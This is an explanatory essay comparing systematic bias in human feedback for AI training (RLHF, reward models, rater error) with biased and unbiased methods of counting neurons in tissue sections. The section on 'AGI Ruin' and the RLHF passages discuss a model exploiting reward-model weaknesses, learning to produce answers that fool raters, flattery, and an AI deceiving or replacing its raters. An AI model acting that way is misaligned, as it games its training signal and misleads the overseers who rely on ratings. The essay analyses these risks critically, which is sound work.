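# Systematic error in human labels for AI training, and what unbiased cell counting teaches about correcting it

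## Random and systematic error in the labels that models learn from

Many AI systems learn from human judgements. People tag images, mark answers as right or wrong, or pick the better of two chatbot replies, and developers train a model to reproduce those judgements or to produce output that people would judge favourably. The judgements contain both random and systematic error. Random error scatters judgements around the truth, and averaging more of them shrinks it towards zero. Systematic error, or bias, shifts judgements in a consistent direction, so averaging does not remove it, and a model can learn it.

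Biologists had a similar problem when they estimated the number of cells in an organ from thin slices of it. The usual counts were biased, and from 1984 biologists began to replace their correction formulas with a different way of sampling. Their experience is a useful comparison for working out which errors in human feedback can be corrected.

### How human judgements become training targets

In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, people label each example (this scan shows a tumour, this comment is abusive), and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Training uses only the label, which stands in for a target quantity, the true value someone wanted to measure, such as whether the patient really has a tumour.

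For a chatbot there is often no single right answer to write down. Tone, tact and helpfulness are hard to specify, and people usually find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. The method that gives their survey its title, RLHF for short, builds on such comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

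1. Developers take a language model that merely continues text and train it on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to questions.
2. Raters compare answers to the same prompt (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts), and developers train a reward model on their choices. The reward model assigns a number to any answer.
3. The chatbot, now called the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores.

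Liu and colleagues use a running example that compares two models' answers about the president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer reply. The reward model learns only from that choice, which would have been the same whether the rater knew the right name or just liked the more careful-sounding answer.

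The scores come out of the choices in an indirect way. Training sets them so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Developers then look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty. It measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the one from step 1, and τ sets its strength. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model and get no better at the task. The need for a penalty is itself a sign that the score is a proxy. A few tens of thousands of human choices end up steering training on answers that no person has read.

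RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and code directly, and AI judges supply much of the preference data that people used to supply. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. But frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still write most of the reference answers that developers use to evaluate models.

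### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are factually correct. The true share is 50%. The raters recognise every correct answer but also pass one wrong answer in five, so on average they mark 60% as correct. Write θ for the target quantity (0.5) and θ̂ for the estimate, which is the share marked correct among n randomly chosen answers. Then:

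- The bias is the average of θ̂ over many repetitions of the exercise, minus θ. Here it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- The variance is the average squared distance of θ̂ from its own average. For yes-or-no labels it is 0.6 × 0.4 / n, or 0.24 / n.
- The mean squared error is the average squared distance of θ̂ from the truth, and it equals bias² + variance.

The last line holds because the error θ̂ − θ is the sum of two differences, θ̂ minus its average and that average minus θ. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations of θ̂ above and below its own average cancel on average.

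The typical size of the random error is the square root of the variance, so it falls with the square root of n. A hundred times more labels make it ten times smaller:

| Labels | Typical random error | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.1 | 0.0124 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.1 | 0.010024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00049 | 0.1 | 0.01000024 |

After the first few hundred labels, adding more barely reduces the mean squared error. The extra labels do narrow the confidence interval, but around the wrong value. With 10,000 labels the usual 95% interval runs from about 59% to 61%, while the truth is 50%. Correct labels on just 25 randomly chosen answers would give a mean squared error of 0.25 / 25 = 0.01, slightly less than that of the million biased labels.

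The developer also can't detect the error from the 10,000 labels alone, because they would look the same if 60% of the answers really were correct and the raters never erred. Telling the two cases apart requires either better labels for at least some of the answers or an assumption about how raters err.

Practitioners use these terms more loosely. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preferences are low-noise and high-bias. If so, money spent on more human labels brings more benefit than the same money spent on more AI labels. But "low" means lower than for AI judges, not zero. In the same book, Lambert warns that human preference data carry subtle biases, such as a preference for flattery, which pass easily to the final model.

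### Where systematic error comes from

Survey researchers have long classified errors by origin, in a scheme called total survey error. *TED-On* (2019), following the survey methodologist Robert Groves and colleagues, divides them mainly into representation errors, which arise in generalising from a sample to a population, and measurement errors, which arise in defining and measuring the thing of interest. *Big data, big problems* (2021) divides measurement errors further. A question can capture a different concept from the one the researcher intended, or capture the right concept badly, for instance because respondents misunderstand it.

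*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes an extension of the scheme from questionnaires to machine-learning data in general. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that survey methodology could improve training and feedback data, because few AI researchers have been taught how to collect data. For labels, the scheme reduces to three questions: which items are sampled, how each is judged, and how the target is defined.

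**Sampling.** If the developer in the example sends raters only the answers that users complained about, the estimated share of correct answers will be too low, even if the raters make no mistakes. If the prompts come mostly from one group of users, the estimate describes that group.

**Judgement.** The raters who pass one wrong answer in five make an error of judgement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement and write the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t as

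label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true value, β_j is an error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is a stable tendency of the rater, and σ_ijt is a passing lapse, for example from tiredness. In one illustration, two raters each label the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. One calls it "unverifiable" on both occasions and the other gets it right both times, so asking the same person again, however often, would not reveal the error.

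The formula shows that whether an error is random or systematic depends on how the labels are averaged. Averaging repeated labels from the same rater removes lapses. Averaging over more raters also removes personal tendencies, if they point in different directions. Neither helps with an item that misleads nearly everyone, and averaging over items doesn't help either if such items mostly mislead in the same direction.

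Chew and colleagues provide good evidence that errors in real labels follow patterns. They analysed 500 items from a language task in which four annotators each decided whether one sentence follows from another. Error rates varied more than twice as much between items as between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale), and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. The figure of nine deserves some caution because the study measured ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves. A more serious limit is that the study cannot measure shared bias, which matters most here. It counted a label as wrong when it differed from an inferred consensus, so a mistake that all four annotators shared would have counted as correct.

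Sometimes the sample is fine and the labels are accurate, but they measure something other than what the model's designers want to know. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe algorithms that "predict one thing, while hoping for another". Designers of a recommender system use predicted clicks to learn what people prefer, although people click mindlessly. A system that automates a radiologist's work predicts diagnoses made in the moment, when the hospital would rather have the radiologist's considered opinion.

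Defining the correct label also means deciding whose judgement counts. Two raters may apply different but stable thresholds for what is offensive, and Chew and colleagues extend their model to let each rater have their own truth. Averaging the two raters' labels then gives a compromise between their standards. Error can't be defined until someone decides whether that compromise is the right target.

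The three are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Choosing answers at random addresses problems with sampling, but it doesn't stop a rater from accepting a mistake because it is fluently written. Expert labels may correct errors of judgement, but the developer may still be measuring the wrong thing.

### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

The best-known statement of the alignment concern about rater error is point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, posted on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that faithfully learns from their feedback learns an unfaithful description of what people want. The best predictive explanation of the ratings has to include the raters' mistakes,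 so it correctly predicts high scores for the cases that mislead raters. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised what raters reward would kill them.

We can check the middle step with the earlier example. Suppose the wrong answers that raters accept are exactly those with plausible-looking references, and that these make up 10% of all answers. A model that judged answers by whether they were correct would disagree with the labels on that 10%. A model that had learned the rule "correct, or wrong with references" would agree with every label. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours that rule, and more strongly as the number of labels grows.

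If the raters had passed the same one in five through inattention, the estimated share would still be 60%, but no feature of the answers would predict the mistake. A model could then do no better than give every wrong answer the same fairly low score, so the correct answers would still rank highest. In Yudkowsky's argument, the harm comes from the errors being regular, and it doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. Point 18 of the list covers the separate worry that an AI might deceive or replace the raters.

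The statistical argument is hard to dispute if its premise holds, because a learner with enough data and capacity will fit whatever regularities the labels contain. But how regular rater errors are is an empirical question, and the lethal conclusion also assumes that the system learns perfectly and maximizes perfectly. Actual reward models fit human choices imperfectly, and the penalty in the training objective keeps the policy near its starting point. Researchers have had to test by experiment whether those imperfections reduce the problem or add to it.

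### Why cell counting is an instructive comparison

Stereology estimates three-dimensional quantities, such as the number of cells in a brain region, from sections or images. A section of brain shows profiles, the flat outlines of the cells it cuts through, and one cell can leave profiles in several sections. Large cells leave more profiles than small ones, so a count of profiles is a biased count of cells, and counting more profiles makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. For decades biologists applied correction formulas, many of which assumed round cells of about equal diameter. *What Counts in Brain Aging* (Long, Mouton and colleagues, 1999) explains that such formulas work quite well when their assumptions hold but give biased estimates when they do not. The disector, a three-dimensional counting method from 1984, does not require assumptions about cell size and shape.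 Several studies that used the new methods then failed to confirm the general loss of neurons with age that researchers had accepted, almost as dogma, since the 1950s. According to *Stereological methods for estimating the total number of neurons and synapses* (West, 1999), participants in the debate over the new methods often confused unbiased estimates with precise ones.

A developer with a million cheap labels and a biologist with a drawer full of tissue sections have much the same choice between two kinds of method. The validity of an assumption-based method depends on assumptions about the things measured, such as the shape of cells or the way raters err. Design-based methods are valid because the investigator controls the random sampling, and in both fields they use the statistics of survey sampling. Long and colleagues describe design-based stereology as no more than a collection of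 methods for sampling tissue, based on principles that people use in many settings outside biology.

The analogy between cell counting and labeling has limits. No sampling scheme can ensure that the observer correctly identifies what is being counted or judged. This requirement, called the recognition condition, is much easier to meet for a stained neuron than for a long answer to a hard question. Also, unlike cells being counted, a policy changes in response to its scores.

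## How counts from thin tissue sections misled biologists

### Why profiles are not cells

Biologists cut tissue into sections, often 5 to 20 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, to see its cells under a microscope. Many cells are taller than that, so they appear in more than one section, and a count of profiles (the cell outlines visible in each section) includes them more than once.

How often this happens depends on the cell's height h, measured at right angles to the sections, and on the section thickness t. A cell that the knife misses appears in one section, and every cut through it adds another. The cuts are t apart and the cell lies at a random position relative to them, so on average h/t cuts go through it. The average number of profiles per cell is therefore

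1 + h/t

In 10 µm sections, a cell 20 µm high leaves three profiles on average, and a cell 5 µm high leaves one and a half. If a tissue contains equal numbers of both, two thirds of the profiles come from the large cells. Shape and orientation also matter because they affect a cell's height in the block. A long, thin cell leaves more profiles when it stands upright than when it lies flat.

### Abercrombie's correction

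Abercrombie, a zoologist at the University of Birmingham, proposed the best-known remedy in *Estimation of Nuclear Population from Microtome Sections* (1946). The paper covers cell nuclei, but its argument holds for any separate object in a tissue.

Pick one point in every cell, say the point halfway up. It can't lie in two sections, so a count of midpoints would include each cell exactly once. The observer can't see midpoints, but can work out what share of the profiles have their midpoint inside the section. A cell shows up in a section if its midpoint lies inside the section or within h/2 above or below it. The profiles in one section therefore come from a layer of thickness t + h, while the midpoints inside it come from a layer of thickness t. If the cells lie at random heights, the number of cells is

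N = profiles × t / (t + h)

When h is about equal to t, which Abercrombie said was common, the uncorrected count is twice the true number.

The formula is right for cells of any size and shape as long as h is their true average height, but finding h requires assumptions. A thin section does not show height, which runs at right angles to it. Abercrombie therefore cut more of the same tissue at right angles and measured height there, which only works if the extra tissue resembles the counted tissue. Those sections also contain slices from near the edge of a nucleus, which look shorter than the whole. If the nuclei are spheres, or ellipsoids that line up with the cutting direction, the slices average π/4, or 79%, of the full height. On that assumption, Abercrombie calculated that 10 µm nuclei in 10 µm sections would give a height about 11% too small and a cell count about 6% too high. The overestimate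 would seldom exceed 10%, which seemed tolerable.

Robert Williams, who annotated Abercrombie's paper in 1998, observes that few users of the formula cut the extra sections. Most measured the width of the nuclei in the sections they already had and used that as the height, which introduces error if elongated nuclei mostly point the same way. Williams adds that neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells) differ in size and need separate corrections. The formula also relies on the knife cutting through a nucleus, but the knife may instead push the whole nucleus into one section or the other.

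Even so, the correction can work well. In one comparison, corrected profile counts came very close to the numbers from a full section-by-section reconstruction of the cell population (cited in Bjerke, Yates and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling up cell-counting efforts in neuroscience through semi-automated methods*).

The more serious problem arises when a researcher compares groups whose cells differ in size. Suppose a brain region holds 1,000 cells, each 20 µm high, and the sections are 10 µm thick. With age, the cells shrink to a height of 10 µm, but none die.

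| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True number of cells | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Height | 20 µm | 10 µm |
| Profiles | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Corrected with h = 20 µm | 1,000 | 667 |
| Corrected with the current height | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A researcher who keeps using the old height reports 667 cells, a false loss of one third. With a fixed h, the correction divides both counts by three, so it leaves their ratio the same as in the raw profile counts and doesn't make the comparison more accurate.

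Abercrombie named a possible case of this problem. A 1937 study of the pituitary gland reported that after removal of the sex glands, one type of cell increased in number and another decreased. The first type had also grown larger and the second smaller, and Abercrombie pointed out that these changes in size might account for the reported changes in number.

The same paper gives a second method that avoids the problem because it doesn't use h. The biologist cuts alternate sections at two thicknesses, say 5 and 12 µm, and subtracts the smaller count from the larger. Cells that poke into a section from outside add the same number of profiles at either thickness, so the subtraction removes them. The difference is the number of midpoints in 7 µm of tissue. In the example above, if the 1,000 cells are spread through a depth of 1,000 µm, there is one midpoint per µm. The two sections show 25 and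 32 profiles on average before the shrinkage, and 15 and 22 afterwards. The difference is 7 both times, which correctly gives 1,000 cells.

Williams calls it the first technically unbiased method he knows of for counting cells in sections, and is puzzled that Abercrombie rated it no better than the formula. One reason may be that it takes more work, because the difference between two counts is noisier than either count. If the counts of 32 and 25 scatter as purely random counts do, a single pair gives a difference of 7 with a typical random error of about 7.5, and the biologist needs a hundred pairs to reduce the error to about a tenth of the estimate. Abercrombie called the formula less laborious on the whole, and thought its systematic error small enough to neglect in most investigations. By 1987 the Science Citation Index listed 1,205 citations of Abercrombie's paper.

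### Density and "representative" sections

Many researchers reported cell density, such as cells per square millimetre of section, instead of estimating the total number of cells in a region. They read a fall in density as a loss of cells, but density also falls when the same cells take up more room. Ochs and Schipke (2021), in *A short primer on lung stereology*, call this mistake the "reference trap".

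Laboratory processing greatly changes the volume of tissue. Ochs and Schipke report that slices of mouse lung shrink to about 60% of their original area when embedded in paraffin wax, which by itself raises a count per square millimetre by two thirds. If all the tissue in a study shrinks equally, the effect cancels when researchers compare groups, but Ochs and Schipke warn against assuming equal shrinkage because researchers who did so have drawn false conclusions.

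Suppose a young and an old sample each contain 1,000 neurons, but after processing the young one takes up 0.85 mm³ and the old one 1 mm³. The densities are 1,176 and 1,000 neurons per mm³, so the old brain seems to have lost 15% of its neurons. Density can also hide a real loss, because a region that loses 10% of its neurons and 10% of its volume has the same density as before.

A density also describes only the sections that researchers counted, and they often chose a few that looked representative. Long and colleagues point out that some of the best-known studies of ageing human brains used sections from the centre of tissue blocks, and that studies of rats used only the middle of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Such a count represents the whole region only if the rest of the region is similar. To compare ages this way, a researcher must also assume that cells are distributed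 the same way within the region throughout life.

Neuron density varies across the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) reports 18.8 million neurons per gram in the frontal part and 30.8 million per gram at the back. Density also varies between the layers of a single area, so moving the counting window slightly can change the count.

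These habits have persisted. Bjerke and colleagues reviewed 1,074 estimates for the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, from 239 articles on rats and mice published between 1980 and 2018. They found that 41% were uncorrected counts or densities, and 60% came from preferential sampling, such as a single section or a few chosen ones.

### The case of neuron loss in normal ageing

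In 1955 the anatomist Harold Brody compared the cortex of people aged 18 to 95 and reported that neurons became steadily sparser with age. Their density fell by up to 50% in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and by 20 to 30% in the visual cortex and the strip that controls movement. Two other areas showed no significant loss. The report attracted a lot of attention, and Peters and Rosene, in *In Aging, Is It Gray or White?*, think it was probably the source of the common remark that a forgetful old person is "losing neurons".

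At least five more studies reported similar declines between 1972 and 1983. Early monkey studies, which also relied on density, found large losses too. Brian Cragg disagreed in 1975 after finding no difference in density between younger and older adults, but this did little to change the general view. Long and colleagues recount that the reported losses became a basis for hypotheses attributing brain ageing to stress hormones, oxidative damage, inflammation or programmed cell death.

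Herbert Haug's challenge to reports of neuron loss with age was the first to have an effect. He examined more than 120 human brains over eight years and found that young brains shrink more than old ones during processing, by as much as 15%. Sections from young brains therefore show higher neuron densities even when the number of neurons is the same. Reports of neuron loss were still appearing after age-dependent shrinkage had been described in print. *Are Neurons of the Human Cerebral Cortex Really Lost During Aging?* (Haug, 1985) cites papers on it from 1980 and 1982.

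After Haug corrected for the difference, neuron density in some areas turned out to increase with age. The same areas lost volume, so the total number of neurons stayed about the same. BioNumbers' *Increase in density of neurons in cortex of females compared with males* reproduces a passage in which Haug calls the lack of change with age surprising.

Shrinkage is unlikely to fully explain Brody's figures, though. If the 15% refers to volume, shrinkage accounts for an apparent loss of 15%, not 50%. A uniform difference in shrinkage also does not explain why some areas showed a large decline and others none.

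Robert Terry and colleagues chose their subjects more carefully. For *Neocortical cell counts in normal human adult aging* (1987), they examined 51 brains from people aged 24 to 100, all clinically normal and with no signs of disease under the microscope. The density of neurons did not change with age. Large neurons became fewer and small ones more numerous, which the group attributed to large neurons shrinking. Counting only large neurons would have shown a loss. The cortex was also thinner in older people, so the constant density implied that some neurons do disappear, but far fewer than researchers had supposed.

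The shrinking neurons make the worked example more realistic. Another commentary, *Morphometry of the human cortex cerebri and corpus striatum during aging* (1991), also reports that neurons get smaller with age but do not decrease in number. Counting profiles in such tissue tends to show a false loss of neurons, even if young and old tissue shrink equally during processing. Long and colleagues note that several studies of the ageing hippocampus in humans and rats applied Abercrombie's correction on the assumption that the cells were round and constant in diameter, although neither is true there.

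Terry's group also suspected that earlier studies had included people with undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease, which starts destroying neurons before anyone notices symptoms. The neurologist Bradley Hyman makes the same criticism in the Harvard Gazette's *Aging Brains Lose Less Than Thought*, saying that averaging normal and diseased brains made it look as if everyone lost neurons. Survey researchers call this a coverage error. The aim was to count neurons in healthy old people, but the sample included people with a disease that becomes more common with age.

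Ten years after Terry's study, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical Neuron Number in Humans*, used the disector to estimate the total number of neurons in each of 94 Danish brains. The averages were 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men. About 9.5% of the neurons disappeared between ages 20 and 90, a smaller difference than the one between the sexes. Density did not change with age here either. Pakkenberg and Gundersen detected the loss only because they also measured the volume of the cortex, which was 12% smaller in old age according to Peters and Rosene.

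Even 9.5% may overstate the loss of neurons in healthy ageing. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues point out that nobody had examined the 94 brains under the microscope to exclude neurodegenerative disease. They excluded brains with such disease from their own study, which used a different technique. They dissolved the tissue, counted the nuclei floating in the liquid, and found no significant loss of neurons in 43 people aged 25 to 87.

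That result does not rule out a modest loss. People differ widely in how many neurons they have (10.2 billion on average in this study, with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion), and few of the 43 were very old. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a decline of about 6% over the whole age range, with a 95% margin of about 22 percentage points either way. The data are therefore as consistent with a loss of 10% as with no loss, but they are not consistent with a loss of 50%. The review *Sex as a Determinant of Age-Related Changes in the Brain* still describes the findings as divergent and lists evidence for substantial loss among them.

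### Why repeating the studies confirmed the error

Abercrombie had argued that comparing two tissues is safer than estimating absolute numbers, because the errors in both point in the same direction. That is true, but they also need to be the same size. Write m for the factor by which a method multiplies the true number of cells. Then

measured old / measured young = (true old / true young) × (m_old / m_young)

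If the multiplicative error m is the same at every age, it cancels when counts are compared as a ratio, so even a method that doubles every count gives the right ratio. In the ageing studies, m changed with age, the variable under study. Young tissue shrank more, neurons in old tissue were smaller, and old samples were more likely to include Alzheimer's cases. Each of these differences biased the result towards a loss of neurons with age.

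Moderate errors of this kind multiply into a large one. Suppose that neurons shorten from 20 to 16 µm with age, so that in 10 µm sections each leaves 2.6 profiles instead of 3. Suppose also that the young tissue shrinks to 85% of the volume of the old, and that one in four of the old brains has undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease and has lost half of its neurons in the region. The density of profiles in the old group is then about (2.6/3) × 0.85 × 0.875 = 0.64 of that in the young group. A researcher would report a 36% loss of neurons, although the healthy old brains have lost none. These numbers are only an illustration, and how much each error contributed to Brody's 50% is unknown.

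A second laboratory that embeds tissue and counts profiles in the same way, and takes old brains from the same sort of population, will find about the same loss. Its agreement with the original study shows that the result was not a fluke of small samples, but is not evidence against an error that both laboratories share. By the 1970s, several independent teams had found an effect in the same direction in more than one species, which would normally be good grounds for believing a finding.

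The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses human raters to compare two chatbots. Suppose both models are correct half the time and raters accept every correct answer, but they also accept one wrong answer in five from the old model and two in five from the new one, which writes more fluently. The old model scores 60% and the new one 70%, although they are equally accurate. A second team of raters with the same bias toward fluent prose would find the same difference.

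Haug and Terry made progress while still counting profiles. Haug measured the shrinkage directly, and Terry's group checked each brain for disease. Both had to suspect a particular error before they could correct it, and correcting one left the others in place. Correcting for shrinkage does not remove Alzheimer's cases from a sample, and neither fix changes the fact that small neurons leave fewer profiles than large ones.

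## How random sampling makes a cell count unbiased

Biologists who use the disector, which D. C. Sterio described in 1984, don't have to correct for cell size, because they count a feature that doesn't depend on size or shape.

### Counting tops instead of profiles

Every cell has one highest point, its top, so a count of tops is a count of cells. A single section doesn't show which cells have their tops in it, but two neighbouring sections do:

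1. The biologist takes two parallel sections a known distance apart. One is the reference section and the other, just above it, is the look-up section.
2. The biologist finds the cell profiles in the reference section.
3. For each one, the biologist checks the look-up section. If the same cell appears there too, it doesn't count. If it doesn't appear, it counts.

If a cell appears in the reference section but not in the one above, its top lies between them. The sections must be close enough together that no cell can fit in the gap unseen. Napper (2018), in *Total Number Is Important*, puts the maximum spacing at about a third of the height of the smallest cell.

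In 5 µm sections, a cell 20 µm high leaves five profiles on average and a cell 40 µm high leaves nine. But each cell leaves only one profile with no matching profile in the section above, so counting only those profiles gives large and small cells the same chance of being counted.

Some researchers have tried a simpler solution, spacing their sections so widely that no cell can appear in two of them. *Basic quantitative morphological methods applied to the central nervous system* (Slomianka, 2021) shows why this fails, using a drawing of a tissue block that contains a region with 18 cells. The biologist cuts the whole block into ten sections, counts profiles in every third section and multiplies by three. The estimate is 24, 30 or 27 cells, depending on the starting section, and the average is 27, which is the number of profiles in all ten sections. Wide spacing prevents the biologist from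 counting a cell twice, but a tall cell is still more likely than a short one to appear in the sample. When Slomianka makes the 18 cells larger, the average estimate rises to 34. A count of cell tops would average 18 for both cell sizes.

Jensen (1991), in *Recent developments in the stereological analysis of particles*, gives the result as a formula:

average count = cells per unit volume × area examined × distance between the sections

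Dividing the count by the area and the distance therefore gives an unbiased estimate of density. Unlike Abercrombie's correction, the formula doesn't include cell height.

An irregular cell, such as a bent one, can leave two separate profiles in one section, and the observer has to treat them as one cell. *The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient for Estimation of Total Number* (Boyce and Gundersen, 2018) recommends counting a small feature that stands out clearly. In most cell types this is the nucleus, or the nucleolus inside it if each cell has exactly one.

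The idea is much older than 1984. According to *Stereology*, a history of the field (Cruz-Orive, 2017), several researchers had used it since the late 19th century, and William Thompson proposed it in 1932 for counting islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. Other researchers overlooked Thompson's work for more than fifty years. The early versions required counting across entire sections, because there was no simple unbiased rule for which cells to count at the edge of a smaller area.

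### Cells at the edge of the frame

A section usually contains too many cells to count, so biologists lay a rectangular frame over part of it. Suppose the frame is 50 µm square and the profiles are squares 10 µm wide, lined up with the frame. If the biologist counts every profile that touches the frame, the count includes profiles centred up to 5 µm outside it. The effective area is 60 × 60 µm instead of 50 × 50 µm, so the count is 44% too high. Counting only profiles that lie entirely inside the frame reduces the effective area to 40 × 40 µm, so the count is 36% too low. Both errors depend on the size of the profiles.

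Hans Jørgen Gundersen published a solution in 1977. Two adjoining edges of the frame, say the left and the bottom, form a forbidden line, which also continues upwards from the top left corner and downwards from the bottom right corner. The biologist counts every profile that lies at least partly inside the frame, unless it touches the forbidden line.

In *Stereology*, Baddeley explains why this works by imagining the whole plane covered with copies of the frame. Each profile then counts in exactly one copy, even if it is large enough to overlap six. With the edges chosen here, that copy is the lowest one the profile touches in the leftmost column it reaches. In any other frame it touches, the profile crosses the forbidden line as it extends left or down. The extensions of the line cross profiles that bend around a corner.

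### The optical disector

Finding the same spot in two physical sections is slow under a light microscope. *Stereology of arbitrary particles* (Gundersen, 1986) describes an alternative for fairly transparent tissue, in which the biologist cuts one thick section and focuses down through it. The microscope shows only a thin layer sharply at a time, so each focal plane serves as a section. The biologist ignores cells already in focus at the top of the chosen depth and counts each new one that comes into focus on the way down. Together with the frame, this creates a counting box with three faces that cells may touch and still be counted, and three that exclude any cell touching them.

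Baddeley gives an example from the filtering units of a human kidney. Three new nuclei came into focus between two focal planes 4 µm apart, in a frame of 527 µm². The estimated density is 3 / (4 × 527) = 0.00142 nuclei per µm³, or about 1.4 million per cubic millimetre.

### Regular intervals from a random start

That density describes one tiny box, so an estimate for a whole organ needs boxes from all over it, placed so that every part has the same chance of selection. Biologists usually do this by systematic uniform random sampling. To sample one section in six, they pick a random number from 1 to 6, start with that section and take every sixth one after it. Each section has a one in six chance of selection because only one of the six possible starts includes it. They place the counting frames in the same way. A frame 50 µm square, repeated every 500 µm in both directions from a random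 starting point, covers 1/100 of the area.

The starting section has to be chosen at random, because a biologist who always begins with the first section that looks good doesn't know each section's chance of being sampled.

Systematic samples are usually more precise than independent random ones because they can't bunch up in one part of the organ. Baddeley reports that when people estimate an area by counting the grid points that fall on it, the variance is proportional to 1/n^1.5 instead of 1/n, where n is the number of points. Four times as many points therefore reduce the variance to an eighth instead of a quarter.

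But sampling at regular intervals can also give very inaccurate estimates. If all the cells happened to lie in every sixth section, and we sampled every sixth section, one of the six possible starting sections would give an estimate six times too high and the other five would give zero, although the average of the six estimates would still be correct.

### The fractionator

The fractionator, which Gundersen introduced in the same 1986 paper, turns the count into a total. Suppose a region contains N cells and each has the same probability p of being in the final count, its inclusion probability. For each cell, write 1 if it is in the count and 0 if it isn't. Over all the possible random starts, this number averages p. The count is the sum of these numbers over all N cells, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

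average count = p + p + … + p = Np

The count divided by p is therefore an unbiased estimate of N. The rule about averages holds even when the selections depend on each other, so the estimate stays unbiased if the cells cluster together or if choosing one section rules out its neighbours. The proof also doesn't depend on the shape or size of the cells. The biologist only has to know p, and p has to be the same for every cell.

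Suppose a biologist takes every sixth section, examines 1/100 of the area of each one and focuses through half of its thickness. The count is 200 cells. Working backwards gives:

| Undoing the sampling of | Multiply by | Estimated number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 2 | 400 below the frames |
| Area | 100 | 40,000 in the sampled sections |
| Sections | 6 | 240,000 in the whole region |

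Each cell had a probability of 1/6 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/1,200 of being counted, and 200 × 1,200 = 240,000.

This calculation uses only fractions, so the fractionator doesn't require the specimen's volume or any assumption about shrinkage (Gundersen, 1986). One sixth of the sections contains one sixth of the cells on average, however much the tissue has shrunk. The difference in shrinkage between young and old brains, which Haug had to measure, would not have affected such a count. The optical version is more vulnerable, because the "half" in the example is the height of the counting box divided by the thickness of the section, and Cruz-Orive warns that tissue distortion can bias this ratio.

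Cruz-Orive mentions that researchers have also used the method outside microscopy, to estimate the number of fruits in an orchard and the total leaf area of plants.

Random sampling has to be planned from the beginning. Ochs and Schipke imagine a researcher whose journal asks for a count after the experiment is over. The laboratory has kept only a few arbitrarily chosen sections of each lung and never measured the lungs' volume. An expert has to tell the researcher that the study can't be rescued. No one can work out afterwards what chance each part of the lung had of ending up on a slide.

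### Unequal chances of selection

The inclusion probabilities don't have to be equal, as long as they are known. In 1952 the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson (not the Thompson who counted islets) published a general estimator for survey samples, in which each observation is divided by its own inclusion probability:

estimated N = sum of 1/p_i over the cells in the sample

Cell i contributes 1/p_i if it is selected and nothing otherwise. It is selected with probability p_i, so its average contribution is p_i × 1/p_i = 1. Adding these averages over all the cells gives N. The fractionator is the special case in which every p_i is the same. The proof fails if any cell has a probability of zero, because that cell can never contribute.

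William Thompson had anticipated this estimator too. The chance that a section hits an islet is proportional to the islet's height, so Thompson proposed measuring each islet's height in serial sections and weighting the islet by the inverse of that height. Unlike a correction formula that uses one average height for all cells, this requires no assumption about shape. Other researchers later used the same procedure to count synapses, the connections between neurons, but it fell out of use because it took too much time.

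Unequal probabilities are most useful for rare cells. Boyce and Gundersen wanted to count a type of bone-forming progenitor cell that usually numbers fewer than 50 in a mouse vertebra. With an ordinary fractionator, most of the frames would be empty. They used the proportionator, which concentrates the search where cells are likely to be:

1. Software divides the sampled sections into tiles (5,000 in their example) and measures how much of each tile has the colour of a stain that marks the cells.
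2. It selects tiles at random, with probabilities proportional to the stained area.
3. An expert counts cells in the selected tiles with the disector. In the example there are 66 tiles, in three independent samples of 22.
4. The software divides each tile's count by the tile's probability and adds up the results for each sample.

A tile with 17 stained pixels might have a 17/343 = 0.0496 probability of being sampled. If the expert finds two cells in that tile, those cells add 2/0.0496 = 40.3 to the estimated count.

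The software doesn't have to be good at recognising cells for this to work. If it mistakes a smear of dye for cells, the expert looks at an empty tile and records zero, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Overlooking cells can reduce precision more. A tile with a single stained pixel has a 1/343 probability of being sampled, so one cell found there adds 343 to the estimate.

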